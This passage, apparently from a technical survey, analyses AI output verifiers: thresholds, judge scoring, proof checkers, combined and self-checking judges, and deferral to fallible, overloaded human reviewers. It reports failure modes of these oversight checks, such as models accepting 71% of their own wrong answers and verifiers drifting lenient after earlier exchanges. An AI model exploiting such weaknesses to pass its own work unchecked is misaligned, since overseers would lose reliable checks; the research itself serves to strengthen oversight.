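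The thresholds in the main results were chosen on the test solutions themselves, which makes every method with an adjustable threshold look better than it is. In a separate test, Nie and colleagues set the thresholds on 100 other valid Putnam solutions, aiming to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. OSVERIFY then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones. Voting could meet the target only by accepting every solution. The sample is small, so 2 rejections in 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 10%.

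An operator who wants to accept outputs without review can't rely on these figures. The trained validator's T/F on Putnam100 is about 9, slightly lower than strict A's. If 1 solution in 20 were valid, about two thirds of the solutions it accepted would be wrong. OSVERIFY may do better at a stricter setting, but Dorner and colleagues proved that results at lenient settings can't establish this.

In a trial with stronger models, OSVERIFY found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the papers' main conclusions still held after correction. The method can therefore find errors that earlier checks missed, but the trial doesn't show how many false alarms the experts also had to read.

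### Finer scores and narrower questions

An AI judge's score may leave out information the judge has about an answer. Suppose that for one answer, a judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, and for another answer, 95% and 5%. If it reports only the most likely score, both answers get a 4. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, gives 4.4 for the first answer and 4.05 for the second.

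Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use this weighted average. They also ask the judge several times and split the question into three criteria: whether the work meets the specification, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs show errors. They tested the method on attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out on a computer's command line. Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the judge scored a successful attempt above a failed attempt at the same task:

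| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 20 score levels | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 to 16 repeated evaluations | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| From one criterion to three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

A judge that reported a single whole-number score tied on 27% of pairs, while the weighted average never tied. Verifier A gives its top 320 patches the same score, so finer scores might rank the patches within that group and increase the maximum precision it can reach.

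Breaking ties can also add errors. Kwok and colleagues compared one pair of attempts 100 times. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, the judge scored the successful attempt higher 12 times, tied 88 times and never scored the failed one higher. With the weighted average over 20 levels, it was right 77 times and wrong 23 times. The weighted average is better for someone who has to pick one of the two attempts, but an operator who could withhold the ties might prefer the whole-number scores.

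These accuracies also come from comparisons within a task. Like the reward-model scores discussed earlier, they don't show that one threshold would work across tasks.

### Tools, tests and proof checkers

A verifier can also use evidence from outside the model. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, found that a language model with 1 billion parameters became much worse at checking sums as the number of terms grew. Letting it write and run code removed most of the decline. Their method multiplies two results:

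final score = tool check (0 or 1) × model's score

An answer keeps the model's score if it passes the tool check and scores zero if it fails. The model's score can reflect faults in reasoning that the tool doesn't check. For factual questions, the tool retrieves documents instead of running code.

Adding tests to a test suite works similarly. A patch has to pass every test, so an extra test can only reduce the number of patches accepted. It improves precision if it rejects a larger share of the accepted wrong patches than of the accepted correct ones. If new tests rejected 60 of the 80 wrong patches that lenient A accepts and no correct ones, A combined with those tests would have exactly B's results. But a test that requires a detail the specification leaves open will also reject correct patches.

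HumanEval+, an expanded set of tests for a coding benchmark, showed that existing test suites can be improved. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) cites a more recent finding that the tests for 28.5% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, accept patches known to be incorrect.

A formal proof checker goes furthest in this direction. For the formal statement itself, F is effectively zero and the checker needs no threshold, so the remaining errors are statements that don't mean what people intended. In the proof language Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, so a theorem that uses this subtraction may differ from the one its author had in mind.

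Such mistakes are more common among accepted proofs than among the statements attempted if they make a statement easier to prove. Contradictory assumptions are an extreme case, because anything can be proved from them. If 2% of formal statements are faulty in this way, and an AI system proves all of those but only 20% of the sound ones, about 9% of its accepted proofs will be of faulty statements. Xin cites an audit in which automated checks of five Lean benchmarks flagged 4,833 possible faults.

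Formal checking also covers only what someone has formalized. Nie and colleagues note that formalizing research proofs still takes a lot of work, which is one reason to improve verifiers that read ordinary mathematical prose.

### Combining verifiers

Several imperfect verifiers can form a good one if they make different mistakes. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, describes the calculation. One verifier multiplies the odds of correctness by its T/F, as shown earlier. If a second verifier's errors are independent of the first's, requiring both to accept multiplies the odds again:

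odds after k verifiers = π/(1 − π) × (T₁/F₁) × (T₂/F₂) × … × (Tₖ/Fₖ)

Two verifiers are independent in the sense used here if, among wrong patches, a pass from one doesn't change the probability that the other will pass the same patch, and the same holds among correct patches. Their verdicts will still agree often overall, because both verifiers respond to correctness.

Suppose an operator had two or three independent verifiers, each as accurate as lenient A:

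| Rule for accepting | T | F | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 0.90 | 0.20 | 540 | 80 | 87.1% |
| Two, both accept | 0.81 | 0.04 | 486 | 16 | 96.8% |
| Three, at least two accept | 0.972 | 0.104 | 583 | 42 | 93.3% |
| Three, all accept | 0.729 | 0.008 | 437 | 3 | 99.3% |

Requiring two acceptances out of three reduces both kinds of error, while requiring all three gives the highest precision.

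These gains shrink quickly when the verifiers make the same mistakes, and disappear if the verifiers are identical. Suppose the second verifier accepts 60 of the 80 wrong patches that A accepts, instead of the 16 expected if their errors were independent. Requiring both to accept then gives 486 correct patches and 60 wrong ones, for a precision of 89.0% instead of 96.8%.

AI judges share many mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of judges, however large, is worth at most about 2.3 to 3.1 independent votes, depending on the dataset. Judges beyond the fifth add almost nothing. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) examined 18 models from six families and found dependence within and between families, so choosing judges from different companies isn't enough to make them independent. Giving less weight to judges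 that depend on the others worked better than a majority vote.

Combining verifiers may help more when they work in different ways. *Theoria* (2026) compared a method that checks each step of an argument with two judges that assess the argument as a whole. The three had similar precision. At least one of them erred on 15 problems, but all three erred on only two. An operator could in principle recover the correct verdict on the other 13, but would have to decide which verifier to trust when they disagree.

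Even these errors were not independent, though the methods often erred on different problems. For each pair of methods, both erred on 14% to 36% of the problems on which at least one did. If the errors were independent and each method made at most 15 in 105 cases, that share would be less than 8%.

Adding weak verifiers can make the result worse. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) trained a model to combine nine verifier outputs. The combination scored 52.3%, compared with 59.3% for the best single verifier. The paper attributes the lower score to weak verifiers, which diluted the useful signal, and to a training set too small for the model to learn how much to trust each verifier.

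### Checking one's own answers

Dependence is probably strongest when a model checks its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), Jin, Zhao and colleagues had six open models answer questions about medical images, then asked each model, in a new conversation, whether its answer was correct. Across five datasets, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

Some of this was general leniency, so Jin and colleagues also had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model wrote each one. They adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. All six judges were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

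Two obvious remedies helped little. When a model answered the question again without seeing its first answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. On a smaller set of questions, marking the relevant part of the image or cropping to it did not reliably help the models separate right answers from wrong ones.

The method that helped, MirageCheck, rechecks each accepted answer by turning it into a question that the image can settle:

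1. The model answers the original question again without seeing its first answer. If the answers differ, it writes a neutral question about what in the image would decide between them.
2. In a new conversation, the model sees only the image and the neutral question, and records what it observes.
3. In another conversation, the model sees the observation and the two answers in random order. The acceptance stands only if the model picks the original answer as the better supported.

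Like OSVERIFY, MirageCheck replaces a broad judgment with a narrower one, but both still require a model capable of making it. *Trust but Verify: Prover-Verifier Deliberation for Selective LLM Prediction* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) shows what happens when the model is not capable. In this method, one model defends an answer by breaking it into three to five claims, and a second model challenges the weakest. The system reports the answer with high confidence only if the second model accepts it and the first never changed it.

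On the GPQA Diamond science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended the answers and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged them. The accepted answers covered 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of them were correct, about 30 points higher than for the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of expert knowledge, weaker pairs of models lost this advantage, and in some cases the accepted answers were less accurate than the rejected ones.

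### Rule-based checkers fail by category

Rule-based checkers don't share a language model's blind spots, but their own errors are just as systematic. Xin tested four checkers that compare mathematical answers with a reference. Xin rewrote each reference answer in equivalent forms, such as by adding a full stop, so every test answer was known to be correct. Across 307,420 verdicts, the checkers' acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%.

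The two lowest-scoring checkers were settings of the same software library, yet they disagreed on half of the cases. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the default setting's wrongful rejections. Removing a trailing full stop before the comparison would raise T without raising F, so it is an unusually easy way to improve discrimination.

Another checker reached a verdict on only 87.3% of inputs, but it accepted every correct answer among them. It failed to parse the rest, including every answer written as a set or interval. An operator who counts these parsing failures as rejections will mistake them for errors of judgment. Sending the unparsed answers to another verifier would recover many of the correct ones.

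The same checker also accepted some wrong answers because it allowed a relative difference of 1 in 10,000. For example, it accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. In Xin's tests, it rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct value was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the correct value was 10,000 or more. Its overall F for these errors was 16%, which does not reflect its performance in either range. Requiring an exact match for whole numbers would prevent these errors.

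Xin generated the rewritten answers by rule, and AI models produce these forms in different proportions. The acceptance rates therefore don't predict how often a checker will be wrong in use, but they show which cases need fixing.

### Telling a better verifier from a stricter one

A new verifier is clearly better at its operating point if it raises T without raising F, or lowers F without lowering T. B meets this test against both of A's settings. It is harder to judge a verifier that accepts fewer wrong outputs but also fewer correct ones, because the old verifier might do the same with a stricter threshold.

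If both verifiers give graded scores, the operator can set their thresholds so that both have the same F, then compare T. At F = 0.05, A accepts 50% of the correct patches and B accepts 90%. Doing this at every F compares the full ROC curves. If the curves cross, which verifier is better depends on the F at which the operator will use it.

Suppose the operator in the earlier example knows only A's lenient and strict settings. Applying the lenient threshold to a random third of the patches and the strict one to the rest gives F = 0.10 and T = 0.63. The vendor's verifier also has F = 0.10, so it improves on A's known performance only if its T is above 0.63. If A has a threshold between the two settings that does better than this mixture, the vendor's verifier needs an even higher T.

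Both verifiers should judge the same labelled cases, so that neither gets an easier sample, and the cases used to set the thresholds should be separate from those used to measure T. The number of wrong cases usually limits how precise the comparison can be. With only 40 wrong patches, a threshold at F = 0.05 accepts about two of them, and accepting one more or one fewer would change the estimate of F by half.

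For a pass/fail verifier, the simplest comparison is with withholding some of the old verifier's passes at random, which lowers T and F in the same proportion. MirageCheck is a good test case because it can only withdraw acceptances, so neither rate can rise. Jin and colleagues report F and balanced accuracy, which is the average of T and 1 − F, and T follows from these:

| Data | Ordinary self-check: T / F | MirageCheck: T / F | T if passes were withdrawn at random |
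|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five datasets | 84% / 73% | 62% / 40% | 45% |
| MedXpert-QA alone | 80% / 76% | 46% / 42% | 44% |

The last column shows the T that would remain if the operator randomly withdrew enough of the ordinary passes to match MirageCheck's F. On average, MirageCheck kept far more correct answers than random withdrawal would have, so it discriminated better. On MedXpert-QA, a set of expert-level questions, it was hardly better than random withdrawal, even though F fell by 34 points. If a report gave only the fall in F, the result would look like a large improvement.

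Precision and coverage may not show which of two verifiers discriminates better. In the experiments by Sedoc and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with a smaller GPT model as verifier gave 97.6% precision at 43% coverage, compared with 84.2% at 77% for the Claude pair. The reported gaps in accuracy between accepted and other answers imply that the GPT pair accepted roughly 54% of correct answers (T) and 5% of incorrect ones (F), while the Claude pair accepted roughly 84% and 54%. Both points could lie on one ROC curve, so the GPT pair could be stricter without discriminating better.

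### When d′ misleads

Signal detection theory offers a way to measure discrimination from a single operating point:

d′ = z(T) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into the corresponding position on a standard normal curve, so z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.90) = 1.28. If the scores of correct and wrong candidates both follow normal distributions with the same spread, d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and it stays constant as the threshold moves. A second quantity, the *criterion*, describes where the threshold lies. A change in d′ would mean a better or worse verifier, while a change in the criterion alone would mean a stricter or more lenient one.

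For the verifiers in the example:

| Setting | z(T) | z(F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, lenient | 1.28 | −0.84 | 2.12 |
| A, strict | 0 | −1.64 | 1.64 |
| B | 1.28 | −1.64 | 2.93 |

The measure correctly puts B first, but it also scores strict A below lenient A, even though they are the same verifier with the same ranking. An operator who switched from the strict threshold to the lenient one could therefore report a gain in discrimination without improving the verifier.

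The reason is that A's scores don't fit the normal model. If they did, a d′ of 2.12 would give T = 0.68 at F = 0.05, and strict A would accept about 410 correct patches instead of 300. An operator with graded scores can check the fit by calculating d′ at several thresholds. If d′ changes by more than sampling noise would explain, comparing T at the same F is safer.

### A verifier that became more lenient

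A verifier's effective threshold can also shift without anyone changing a setting. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked three open models to look for errors in step-by-step solutions to math problems. Some conversations already contained an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution, while others contained an unrelated exchange of the same length. The request to check the new solution was identical every time.

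After the checking-and-repair exchange, the rate at which models wrongly flagged correct solutions fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings. This drop alone doesn't show that the models became better checkers, because it doesn't measure how often they caught incorrect solutions.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri therefore also tested 929 solutions that contained errors. The criterion was more lenient than with no earlier exchange in all 15 combinations, and in 13 the change remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The change in d′ was not significant after correction in any combination, but discrimination may still have changed, because the test for d′ was only half as sensitive as the test for the criterion. Estimates of d′ also rose slightly in 13 of the 15 combinations. The rise could reflect a small real gain. It could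 also occur if the scores depart from the normal model as A's do, because loosening A's threshold raises d′ too.

The effect may not apply to every verifier. The three models came from a larger group screened for whether their verdicts responded to changes in wording. One of the two excluded models wrongly flagged more correct solutions after the checking-and-repair exchange.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri consider the shift beneficial in their main tests, because balanced accuracy rose in all 15 combinations. In a hand check of 50 wrongful flags from one model, 41 were plainly mistaken, so a more lenient model had many bad flags to drop. An operator who releases whatever passes should look at T/F instead. For the main wording, the reported rates work out as follows:

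| Model | T, before → after | F, before → after | T/F, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.815 → 0.843 | 0.092 → 0.095 | 8.9 → 8.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.768 → 0.803 | 0.099 → 0.115 | 7.8 → 7.0 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.309 → 0.374 | 0.031 → 0.043 | 10.0 → 8.7 |

With Ministral as the verifier and a base rate of 0.60, precision would fall from 93.7% to 92.9%, even though Ministral's balanced accuracy rose by 2.6 points. An operator should therefore calibrate a verifier with the same kind of conversation history it will have in use, and recheck it if that history changes.

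## What happens to withheld cases, and what each remedy costs

At its strict setting, verifier A withholds 680 of the 1,000 patches, and 300 of those are correct. The consequences depend on what the operator does with them. An operator who abstains discards them or has the coding model try again. The loss is small if correct patches are common, and large if they are as rare as valid proofs of hard theorems. An operator who defers holds the patches for a stronger verifier or a person, who takes time over each one and sometimes misjudges it.

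Chow's rule accounts for the reviewer's time but not the reviewer's mistakes. A rule that accounts for both has to compare how likely the verifier and the reviewer are to make a mistake.

### When the reviewer is worse than the verifier

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argue that a model's uncertainty is not enough reason to pass a case on. In their example, a model checks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and can pass cases to a doctor. If the model does badly on melanomas without pigment but the doctor does even worse, the model should decide those cases, however high its uncertainty. Cases of another illness that the doctor knows very well should go to the doctor, even when the model's confidence is fairly high.

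They call this approach *learning to defer*. Let s be 1 if the system defers a case and 0 if the model decides it. The system's total loss is

loss = Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × reviewer's loss]

Earlier work on rejection used a constant in place of the reviewer's loss. Madras and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to using the reviewer's loss, with suitable penalties for deferring, if that loss is the same on every case. This is true of a reviewer who is always right, but not of one who is good at some cases and bad at others.

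Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when all errors cost the same and reviews are free. The system should defer when

P(reviewer is right on this case) ≥ P(model's best answer is right on this case)

Relying on the reviewer's average accuracy can lead a system to defer the wrong cases. Suppose a verifier's verdicts on an ordinary patch and a database patch each have an 80% chance of being right, and the reviewer is right on 95% of ordinary patches but only 70% of database patches. The system should defer the ordinary patch to the reviewer and keep the verifier's verdict on the database patch. If reviews cost money, the system should defer only when the reviewer's advantage in accuracy, multiplied by the loss from an error, exceeds the cost of the review.

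To learn this rule from data, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. The model divides a total probability of 1 among the options, and training minimizes

−log(share of the right answer) − m × log(share of "defer")

Here m is 1 if the reviewer was right on that training case and 0 otherwise, and e is the probability that the reviewer is right. At the minimum, each answer's share is its probability of being right divided by 1 + e, and the share of "defer" is e/(1 + e). If the best answer is 60% likely to be right and the reviewer is 90% likely, the shares are 0.32 and 0.47, so the model defers. Both shares have the same denominator, so comparing them is the same as comparing the two probabilities.

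A simpler method is to train the model alone, estimate separately how often the reviewer is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the model has limited capacity. In their example, the data contain two groups and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A linear classifier trained to fit both groups fits neither. Training it together with the deferral rule lets it fit the smaller group while the expert handles the larger one. An operator who can't retrain the verifier has to use the simpler method. Both methods require a record of the reviewer's decisions on cases with known answers.

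### Choosing among several reviewers

A withheld patch could go to a second AI judge, a junior engineer or a senior one. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a cost for each expert that combines a penalty for errors with a fixed fee. The system sends each case to the expert with the lowest expected cost.

For example, suppose a patch has a 20% chance of being wrong. The price of a human review is 1, and a wrong decision costs c:

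| Option | Fee | Chance of a wrong decision | Cost if c = 5 | Cost if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the patch | 0 | 20% | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Ask a second AI judge | 0.05 | 8% | 0.45 | 1.65 |
| Ask a person | 1 | 1% | 1.05 | 1.20 |

The AI judge is the best choice at moderate stakes, and the person is the best choice once c exceeds about 13.6.

Learning such a rule can be expensive, because the standard method needs every expert's decision on every training case. DeSalvo and colleagues instead pick one expert at random for each case. They request that expert's decision with a probability that depends on how much the remaining plausible routing rules disagree about the expert. Decisions that were less likely to be requested get a higher weight, which keeps the estimates unbiased. The method matched the standard one's accuracy with fewer than 40% of the expert queries, but it assumes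 that the right answer to each training case is already available.

### Accept, reject or pay for a check

So far, every patch that A withholds goes to a reviewer. But only 60 of the lowest-scoring 380 are correct, so it may be cheaper to reject them all unread. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) analyse a system that can accept or reject a response based on a cheap score, or request *strong verification*, such as a human inspection, and follow the result. They treat the strong verifier's verdict as correct by definition.

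Take the price of a strong check as 1. Let a be the cost of accepting a wrong response and b the cost of rejecting a correct one. If the cheap score w is calibrated, accepting costs a(1 − w) on average and rejecting costs bw. The system should choose the cheapest option for each response, so its average cost is

V = average of min{1, a(1 − w), bw}

A strong check costs less than rejection when w is above 1/b, and less than acceptance when w is below 1 − 1/a. The best policy therefore rejects below 1/b, accepts above 1 − 1/a, and runs the check in between. The upper threshold is Chow's rule again. If 1/a + 1/b is greater than 1, there is no middle region, and the system should never run the check.

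The table applies this to A's calibrated scores, with a = 10 and b = 4. The thresholds are 0.25 and 0.90, and the cheapest option in each row is in bold:

| A's calibrated score | Patches | Accept | Reject | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9375 | 320 | **0.63** | 3.75 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 2.00 | 3.20 | **1** |
| 0.158 | 380 | 8.42 | **0.63** | 1 |

The total cost per 1,000 patches is equivalent to 740 reviews. Accepting the top group and reviewing the other 680 patches would cost 880.

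Kiyani and colleagues use the formula to separate calibration from *sharpness*, which is how often the scores are close to 0 or 1. A verifier that gave every patch a calibrated score of 0.60 would leave the operator reviewing all 1,000 patches. Verifier B accepts 560 patches, of which 96.4% are correct. Of the other 440, 13.6% are correct. With the same a and b, the operator should accept the first group and reject the second, for a total cost of 440. Compared with A, B saves the equivalent of 300 reviews per 1,000 patches, before counting B's own cost.

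### Learning the two thresholds in use

The formula needs calibrated scores and a stable source of cases. Kiyani and colleagues also present an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification (SSV), that needs neither. The user sets α, a limit on the share of wrong responses that the system accepts unchecked, and β, a limit on the share of correct responses that it rejects unchecked. SSV then adjusts both thresholds as it runs.

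When a strong check finds a wrong response, the algorithm raises the acceptance threshold by η(1 − α) if the response scored above it and lowers it by ηα if not, where η is a step size. With α = 0.05, one step up cancels 19 steps down, so the threshold tends to settle where about 5% of wrong responses score above it. When the check finds a correct response, the algorithm adjusts the rejection threshold in the same way, with the directions reversed.

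These updates require the strong verifier to check some responses that the system would otherwise accept or reject unchecked. Without these checks, the threshold could drift so low that the system accepted almost everything and its errors went undetected. SSV therefore sends a small random share q of these responses to the strong verifier and divides the resulting threshold update by q, so a response with a 1 in 10 chance of being checked counts ten times.

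Kiyani and colleagues prove that both error rates stay within their limits plus a margin that shrinks slowly as cases accumulate. With q = 0.1, η = 0.05 and 90% confidence, the margin is 56 percentage points after 400 wrong responses and about 4 points after 40,000. The algorithm did much better in their tests, where a target of 5% led to final error rates between 4.3% and 5.4%. However, the step sizes and starting thresholds differed from test to test, so an operator may have to tune them. The limit α applies to F, not to the accepted-error rate, so precision still depends on the base rate.

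One experiment used small Sudoku puzzles, which a language model solved one digit at a time. The last column below shows the accuracy of a simple alternative that uses strong verification throughout on a random share of the puzzles and none on the rest, with the same average number of checks:

| Method | Strong checks per puzzle | Puzzles solved | Random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong verification of every step | 5.32 | 44.2% | 44.2% |
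| SSV, α = β = 0.01 | 2.87 | 43.1% | 39.3% |
| SSV, α = β = 0.05 | 2.06 | 42.1% | 37.7% |
| SSV, α = β = 0.10 | 1.24 | 39.0% | 36.1% |
| SSV, α = β = 0.30 | 0.68 | 34.5% | 35.0% |
| Cheap score only | 0 | 33.6% | 33.6% |

At strict targets, SSV achieved nearly all the benefit of strong verification with about half the checks, but at the loosest target it did no better than the random mix.

The saving was smaller on the hardest MATH competition problems. SSV solved 60% with 2 strong checks per problem, while full verification solved 63.5% with 2.8. The weak verifier's scores were also less sharp on these problems, with an average distance from 0.5 of 0.36, compared with 0.47 on easy problems. The maximum possible distance is 0.5.

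SSV uses only the score, so its limits hold on average over all cases. It could meet them while accepting most of the wrong database patches.

### Giving the judge more evidence

An uncertain case can go back to the same judge with more evidence. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, a language model first decides from memory whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its uncertainty is low enough, the verdict stands. Otherwise the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and has the model judge again. If the new verdict doesn't meet a second uncertainty threshold, the system abstains. Coverage here includes both "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts.

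The table shows coverage with an error limit of 20%, for Qwen3-8B judging answers from the same model:

| Questions | Memory only | With web search | With web search, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 5% |

The gains in the third column are large, but the guarantee does not cover them because the system picks the best of many threshold pairs without correcting for the number it tried. The last column shows the gains after a Bonferroni correction, which removes the entire gain on NQ-Open.

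The correction is very conservative, because neighbouring thresholds select almost the same cases. In the experiments, average error rates stayed within the limit even without the correction. An operator could avoid most of the loss by choosing the pair on one labelled set and then testing only that pair on another.

Web evidence may also explain less of the gain in coverage than the paper claims. As a control, the researchers used the second prompt without search results. Coverage on HotpotQA still rose from 5% to 57%, about three quarters of the total gain, and coverage on TriviaQA reached 83%. The text states that controls without retrieval reached at most 7%, but the paper's own table contradicts this. The paper reports no such control for the other two datasets, so the evidence may have mattered more there. The judge's accuracy over all cases rose with the search results, from 54% to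 79% on NQ-Open and from 44% to 88% on PopQA.

When the researchers repeated the searches about three months later, many of the pages were different, but the thresholds still kept average error rates within the limits.

The system still leaves some cases undecided and flags them for human review. The experiments included no human reviewers, so the coverage figures leave out the cost of those reviews and any mistakes in them.

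### The price of each remedy

To compare a stricter threshold with a better verifier, take one human review as the unit of cost. Suppose that reviewers read every withheld patch and are always right, and that each wrong patch accepted without review costs c. Verifier B also has a cost of its own, K per 1,000 patches, which covers building it, running it and labelling data for it:

| Remedy | Reviews | Wrong patches accepted | Total cost |
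|---|---|---|---|
| None (lenient A) | 380 | 80 | 380 + 80c |
| Stricter threshold (strict A) | 680 | 20 | 680 + 20c |
| Better verifier (B) | 440 | 20 | 440 + 20c + K |

The stricter threshold is worth using when c is greater than 5, as in the earlier cost comparison. B accepts as few wrong patches as strict A but needs 240 fewer reviews, so it is the better choice when K is below 240, however much an error costs.

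How much B is worth depends on the cheapest way to use A without it:

| Cost of an error (c) | Cheapest use of A | Cost with A | Cost with B, before K | Highest K worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lenient | 540 | 480 | 60 |
| 5 | Lenient or strict | 780 | 540 | 240 |
| 10 | Strict | 880 | 640 | 240 |
| 20 | Review every patch | 1,000 | 840 | 160 |
| 30 | Review every patch | 1,000 | 1,040 | None |

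B is most valuable when errors are moderately harmful. If errors do little harm, the operator can tolerate lenient A's errors. If errors are very harmful, even B's 20 errors are too many, and the operator should review every patch.

Much of K is a fixed cost, so whether B is worth building depends on the number of patches. Suppose B costs as much as 6,000 reviews to build and 40 reviews per 1,000 patches to run. After running costs, it then saves 200 reviews per 1,000 patches compared with strict A, and recovers its building cost after 30,000 patches. A stricter threshold costs almost nothing to build, although the operator still needs labelled cases to set it. OSVERIFY's results on proofs suggest that the saving in reviews can be larger for tasks with few correct candidates.

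If the operator discards withheld patches, the comparison depends on v, the value of a correct patch. Strict A loses 300 correct patches and lenient A loses 60, so the stricter threshold is worthwhile only if c is greater than 4v. B also loses 60, and it is better than strict A when K is below 240v. This strongly favors the better verifier if correct patches are valuable and hard to replace.

If each withheld patch loses some value while it waits, the operator can add that loss to the price of a review.

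### When reviewers make mistakes

Suppose reviewers accept a share f of the wrong patches they see. A stricter threshold then prevents only 60(1 − f) errors for its 300 extra reviews, so it pays when

c > 5 / (1 − f)

If reviewers miss 20% of wrong patches, c has to exceed 6.25. The relevant f is the miss rate for the 60 wrong patches that only the stricter threshold withholds. A gave these patches fairly high scores, and they may look convincing to a person too. If reviewers miss half of them, c has to exceed 10, and if they miss three quarters, it has to exceed 20.

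The disagreements among human raters in *Trust or Escalate* suggest that withheld cases may also be harder for people. A reviewer's accuracy on a random sample may therefore overstate their accuracy on these cases.

Sending every withheld patch to fallible reviewers can even make the released patches less reliable. The next table supposes that reviewers accept 20% of wrong patches and reject 5% of correct ones:

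| Policy | Reviews | Correct released | Wrong released | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient A, review the rest | 380 | 597 | 144 | 80.6% |
| Strict A, review the rest | 680 | 585 | 96 | 85.9% |
| Strict A, review the middle 300, reject the bottom 380 | 300 | 528 | 32 | 94.3% |
| B, review the rest | 440 | 597 | 96 | 86.1% |
| B, reject the rest | 0 | 540 | 20 | 96.4% |

Adding human review lowers lenient A's precision from 87.1% to 80.6% because the queue has a low base rate of correct patches. Only 60 of the 380 patches in the queue are correct, so reviewers with these error rates release 57 correct patches and 64 wrong ones. B's queue has an even lower base rate because B has already accepted most of the correct patches. The two policies that reject the lowest-scoring patches unread have much higher precision, but they lose 57 to 69 correct patches per 1,000.

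A reviewer's error rate can also change during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in an image-labelling dataset who passed its attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of a session to the second.

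One proposed deferral rule compares the model's reliability with the reviewer's current reliability, which a neural network estimates from the reviewer's recent record. The system defers fewer cases as a reviewer tires and more as the reviewer recovers. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, this rule was more accurate than one that ignored time. The reviewers in these tests were simulated, though some followed the accuracy curves of real people. In practice, somebody also has to check some of the reviewer's decisions to give the system a record to learn from.

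### When reviewers run out of time

The cost comparison also assumes that the operator can always buy another review at the same price. Moving A from its lenient to its strict setting raises the number of reviews from 380 to 680, about 1.8 times as many. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer rose by a similar factor, doubling. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

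Reviewers can read carefully and still approve without comment, so this doesn't prove that they missed more defects, but it suggests that an operator who doubles the queue shouldn't expect twice as much careful review. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored also took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging, after adjustment for author, month and size.

In a survey of 239 developers for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects. Developers quoted in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) link the extra volume to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Both sources rely on developers' accounts of their own work, not on counts of missed defects.

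A fixed limit on reviews can rule out the stricter threshold. If reviewers can handle only 450 patches for every 1,000 written, strict A would add 230 to a backlog that never clears. The operator could apply the strict setting to a random 23% of patches and the lenient setting to the rest, but this would use all 450 reviews and still accept 66 wrong patches. B needs only 440 reviews and accepts 20 wrong patches.

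When reviewers have different limits, the system also has to divide the cases among them. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes DeCCaF, a method that does this while weighting the two kinds of error differently.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the best rule for a queue. Each case in the queue has a holding cost for every round that it waits. Adding a case therefore costs the price of a review plus the expected increase in future costs. Writing M for this total and c for the cost of an error, the system should defer a case when its chance of being correct is below

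1 − M/c

This is Chow's rule with a review cost that depends on the backlog. Suppose c is 10, a review costs 1, holding a case costs 0.05 per round, and reviewers finish a case in half of the rounds. If we ignore later arrivals, a case that joins an empty queue adds 0.1 in holding costs, so the acceptance threshold is 0.89. If 19 cases are already waiting, a new case adds 2 in holding costs, and the threshold falls to 0.70. The system should then accept the patches in A's middle group, 80% of which are correct, instead of sending them for review.

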